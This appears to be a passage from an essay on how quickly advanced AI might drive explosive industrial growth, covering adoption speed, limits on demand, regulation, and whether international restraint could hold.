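Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that the last step takes decades because organisations, laws and habits have to change. Factories, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came much later, after owners had redesigned whole buildings around electric power.

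Binder thinks AGI would spread more quickly than earlier machines because adopting it would be like hiring skilled workers, which a company can do without reorganizing. He notes that people have adopted generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code) faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. This is good evidence about office work, where trying a new AI system costs little and a bad result is usually easy to reverse, but weaker evidence about steelworks and power stations. New companies could avoid some of the delay by building automated plants from scratch, but they would still have to satisfy insurers, safety inspectors and planning authorities.

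Demand might also run out. FAI gives the example of a pizzeria that gets more efficient the more pizza it makes, but eventually its customers want no more. It argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty "ghost cities".

People would have uses for at least the first three doublings, if Binder is right about how much it would take to give everyone a wealthy American's living standard. But if AI had taken most people's wages, what they could afford would depend on what governments or the owners of machines gave them. A military race could keep factories busy even if households were poor, because it doesn't depend on consumer spending. So weak demand is more likely to slow an industrial explosion in a peaceful world with very unequal incomes than in a world where rival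 countries are arming.

### Could governments hold growth back?

Forethought says Binder's result of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that make factories more expensive, since the American production data already include the cost of obeying such rules. But it doesn't follow that the result would hold if governments banned robots from certain jobs, required a person to approve each decision or denied permits for new plants, because cheaper machines wouldn't overcome these restrictions.

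Erdil and Besiroglu expect people to get around bans on AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and companies to export machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws as useless. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about whether a country can refuse to use one at home. Nuclear power is the usual example of successful refusal, but Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would be so valuable, economically and militarily, that a closer comparison is nuclear weapons, whose spread arms control has slowed but not stopped.

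Binder's main argument against lasting restraint is competition. If one American state bans the robots, investors will build in a neighbouring one. (When Texas stopped approving data centres in 2026, developers could still apply elsewhere.) If the United States refuses the technology and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing it, and the temptation to use it would not fade.

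The first requirement for coordinated restraint is that governments can detect cheating. An industrial explosion is easier to police than an intelligence explosion because mines, smelters and power stations are hard to hide from satellites. Erdil and Besiroglu note that better algorithms make AI cheaper to train, so enforcing limits on training would take more and more surveillance.

Governments would also need time to respond, and how much they had would depend on who broke the agreement. By the earlier arithmetic for self-copying factories, a country with 1% of world industry that doubled its output every year would need between six and seven years to match the rest of the world, even if the rest didn't grow. A country with 30% would need about 15 months. The slow first doubling would add some years in both cases. An agreement could therefore survive for a while if a country with little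 industry broke it, but not if a leading industrial power refused to join.

Finally, the members would have to punish cheating while they were still strong enough to do so, and to trust that restraint served them better than a race. Controlling supplies would help. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines lets a few governments restrict everyone's supply of chips, though they have much less control over steel or simple robots. A treaty that allowed growth of, say, 10% a year might last longer than a ban, because members would give up less by obeying it.

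Competition is a good reason to think that restraint would eventually fail, but it doesn't show how soon. Restraint would only have to last for decades for the physical economy to lag decades behind AI. It could also widen the gap between the two explosions, because governments that stopped companies from building robot factories might still fail to stop AI research on chips that companies already owned.

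### What growth models can't settle

Most models that predict explosive growth, like Binder's, assume that machines can do all or nearly all work. To make a forecast from such a model, one has to multiply the chance that this assumption comes true in time by the chance that explosive growth would follow. For example, if there is a 60% chance that full automation follows superhuman AI within ten years, and a 50% chance that explosive growth follows full automation, the chance of both is 30%. The slow growth in weak-link models likewise depends on assumptions about which tasks people will keep.

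We can't tell from past growth which assumptions are right. Jones and Tonetti made three versions of their projection for American business as a whole. In one, machines can never do the last 3% of tasks. In another, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the third, machines take over everything at a finite date, and growth explodes. All three fit the historical data, and their growth paths remain indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Evidence about whether robots can do the remaining work would let us distinguish between them much sooner than economic statistics would.
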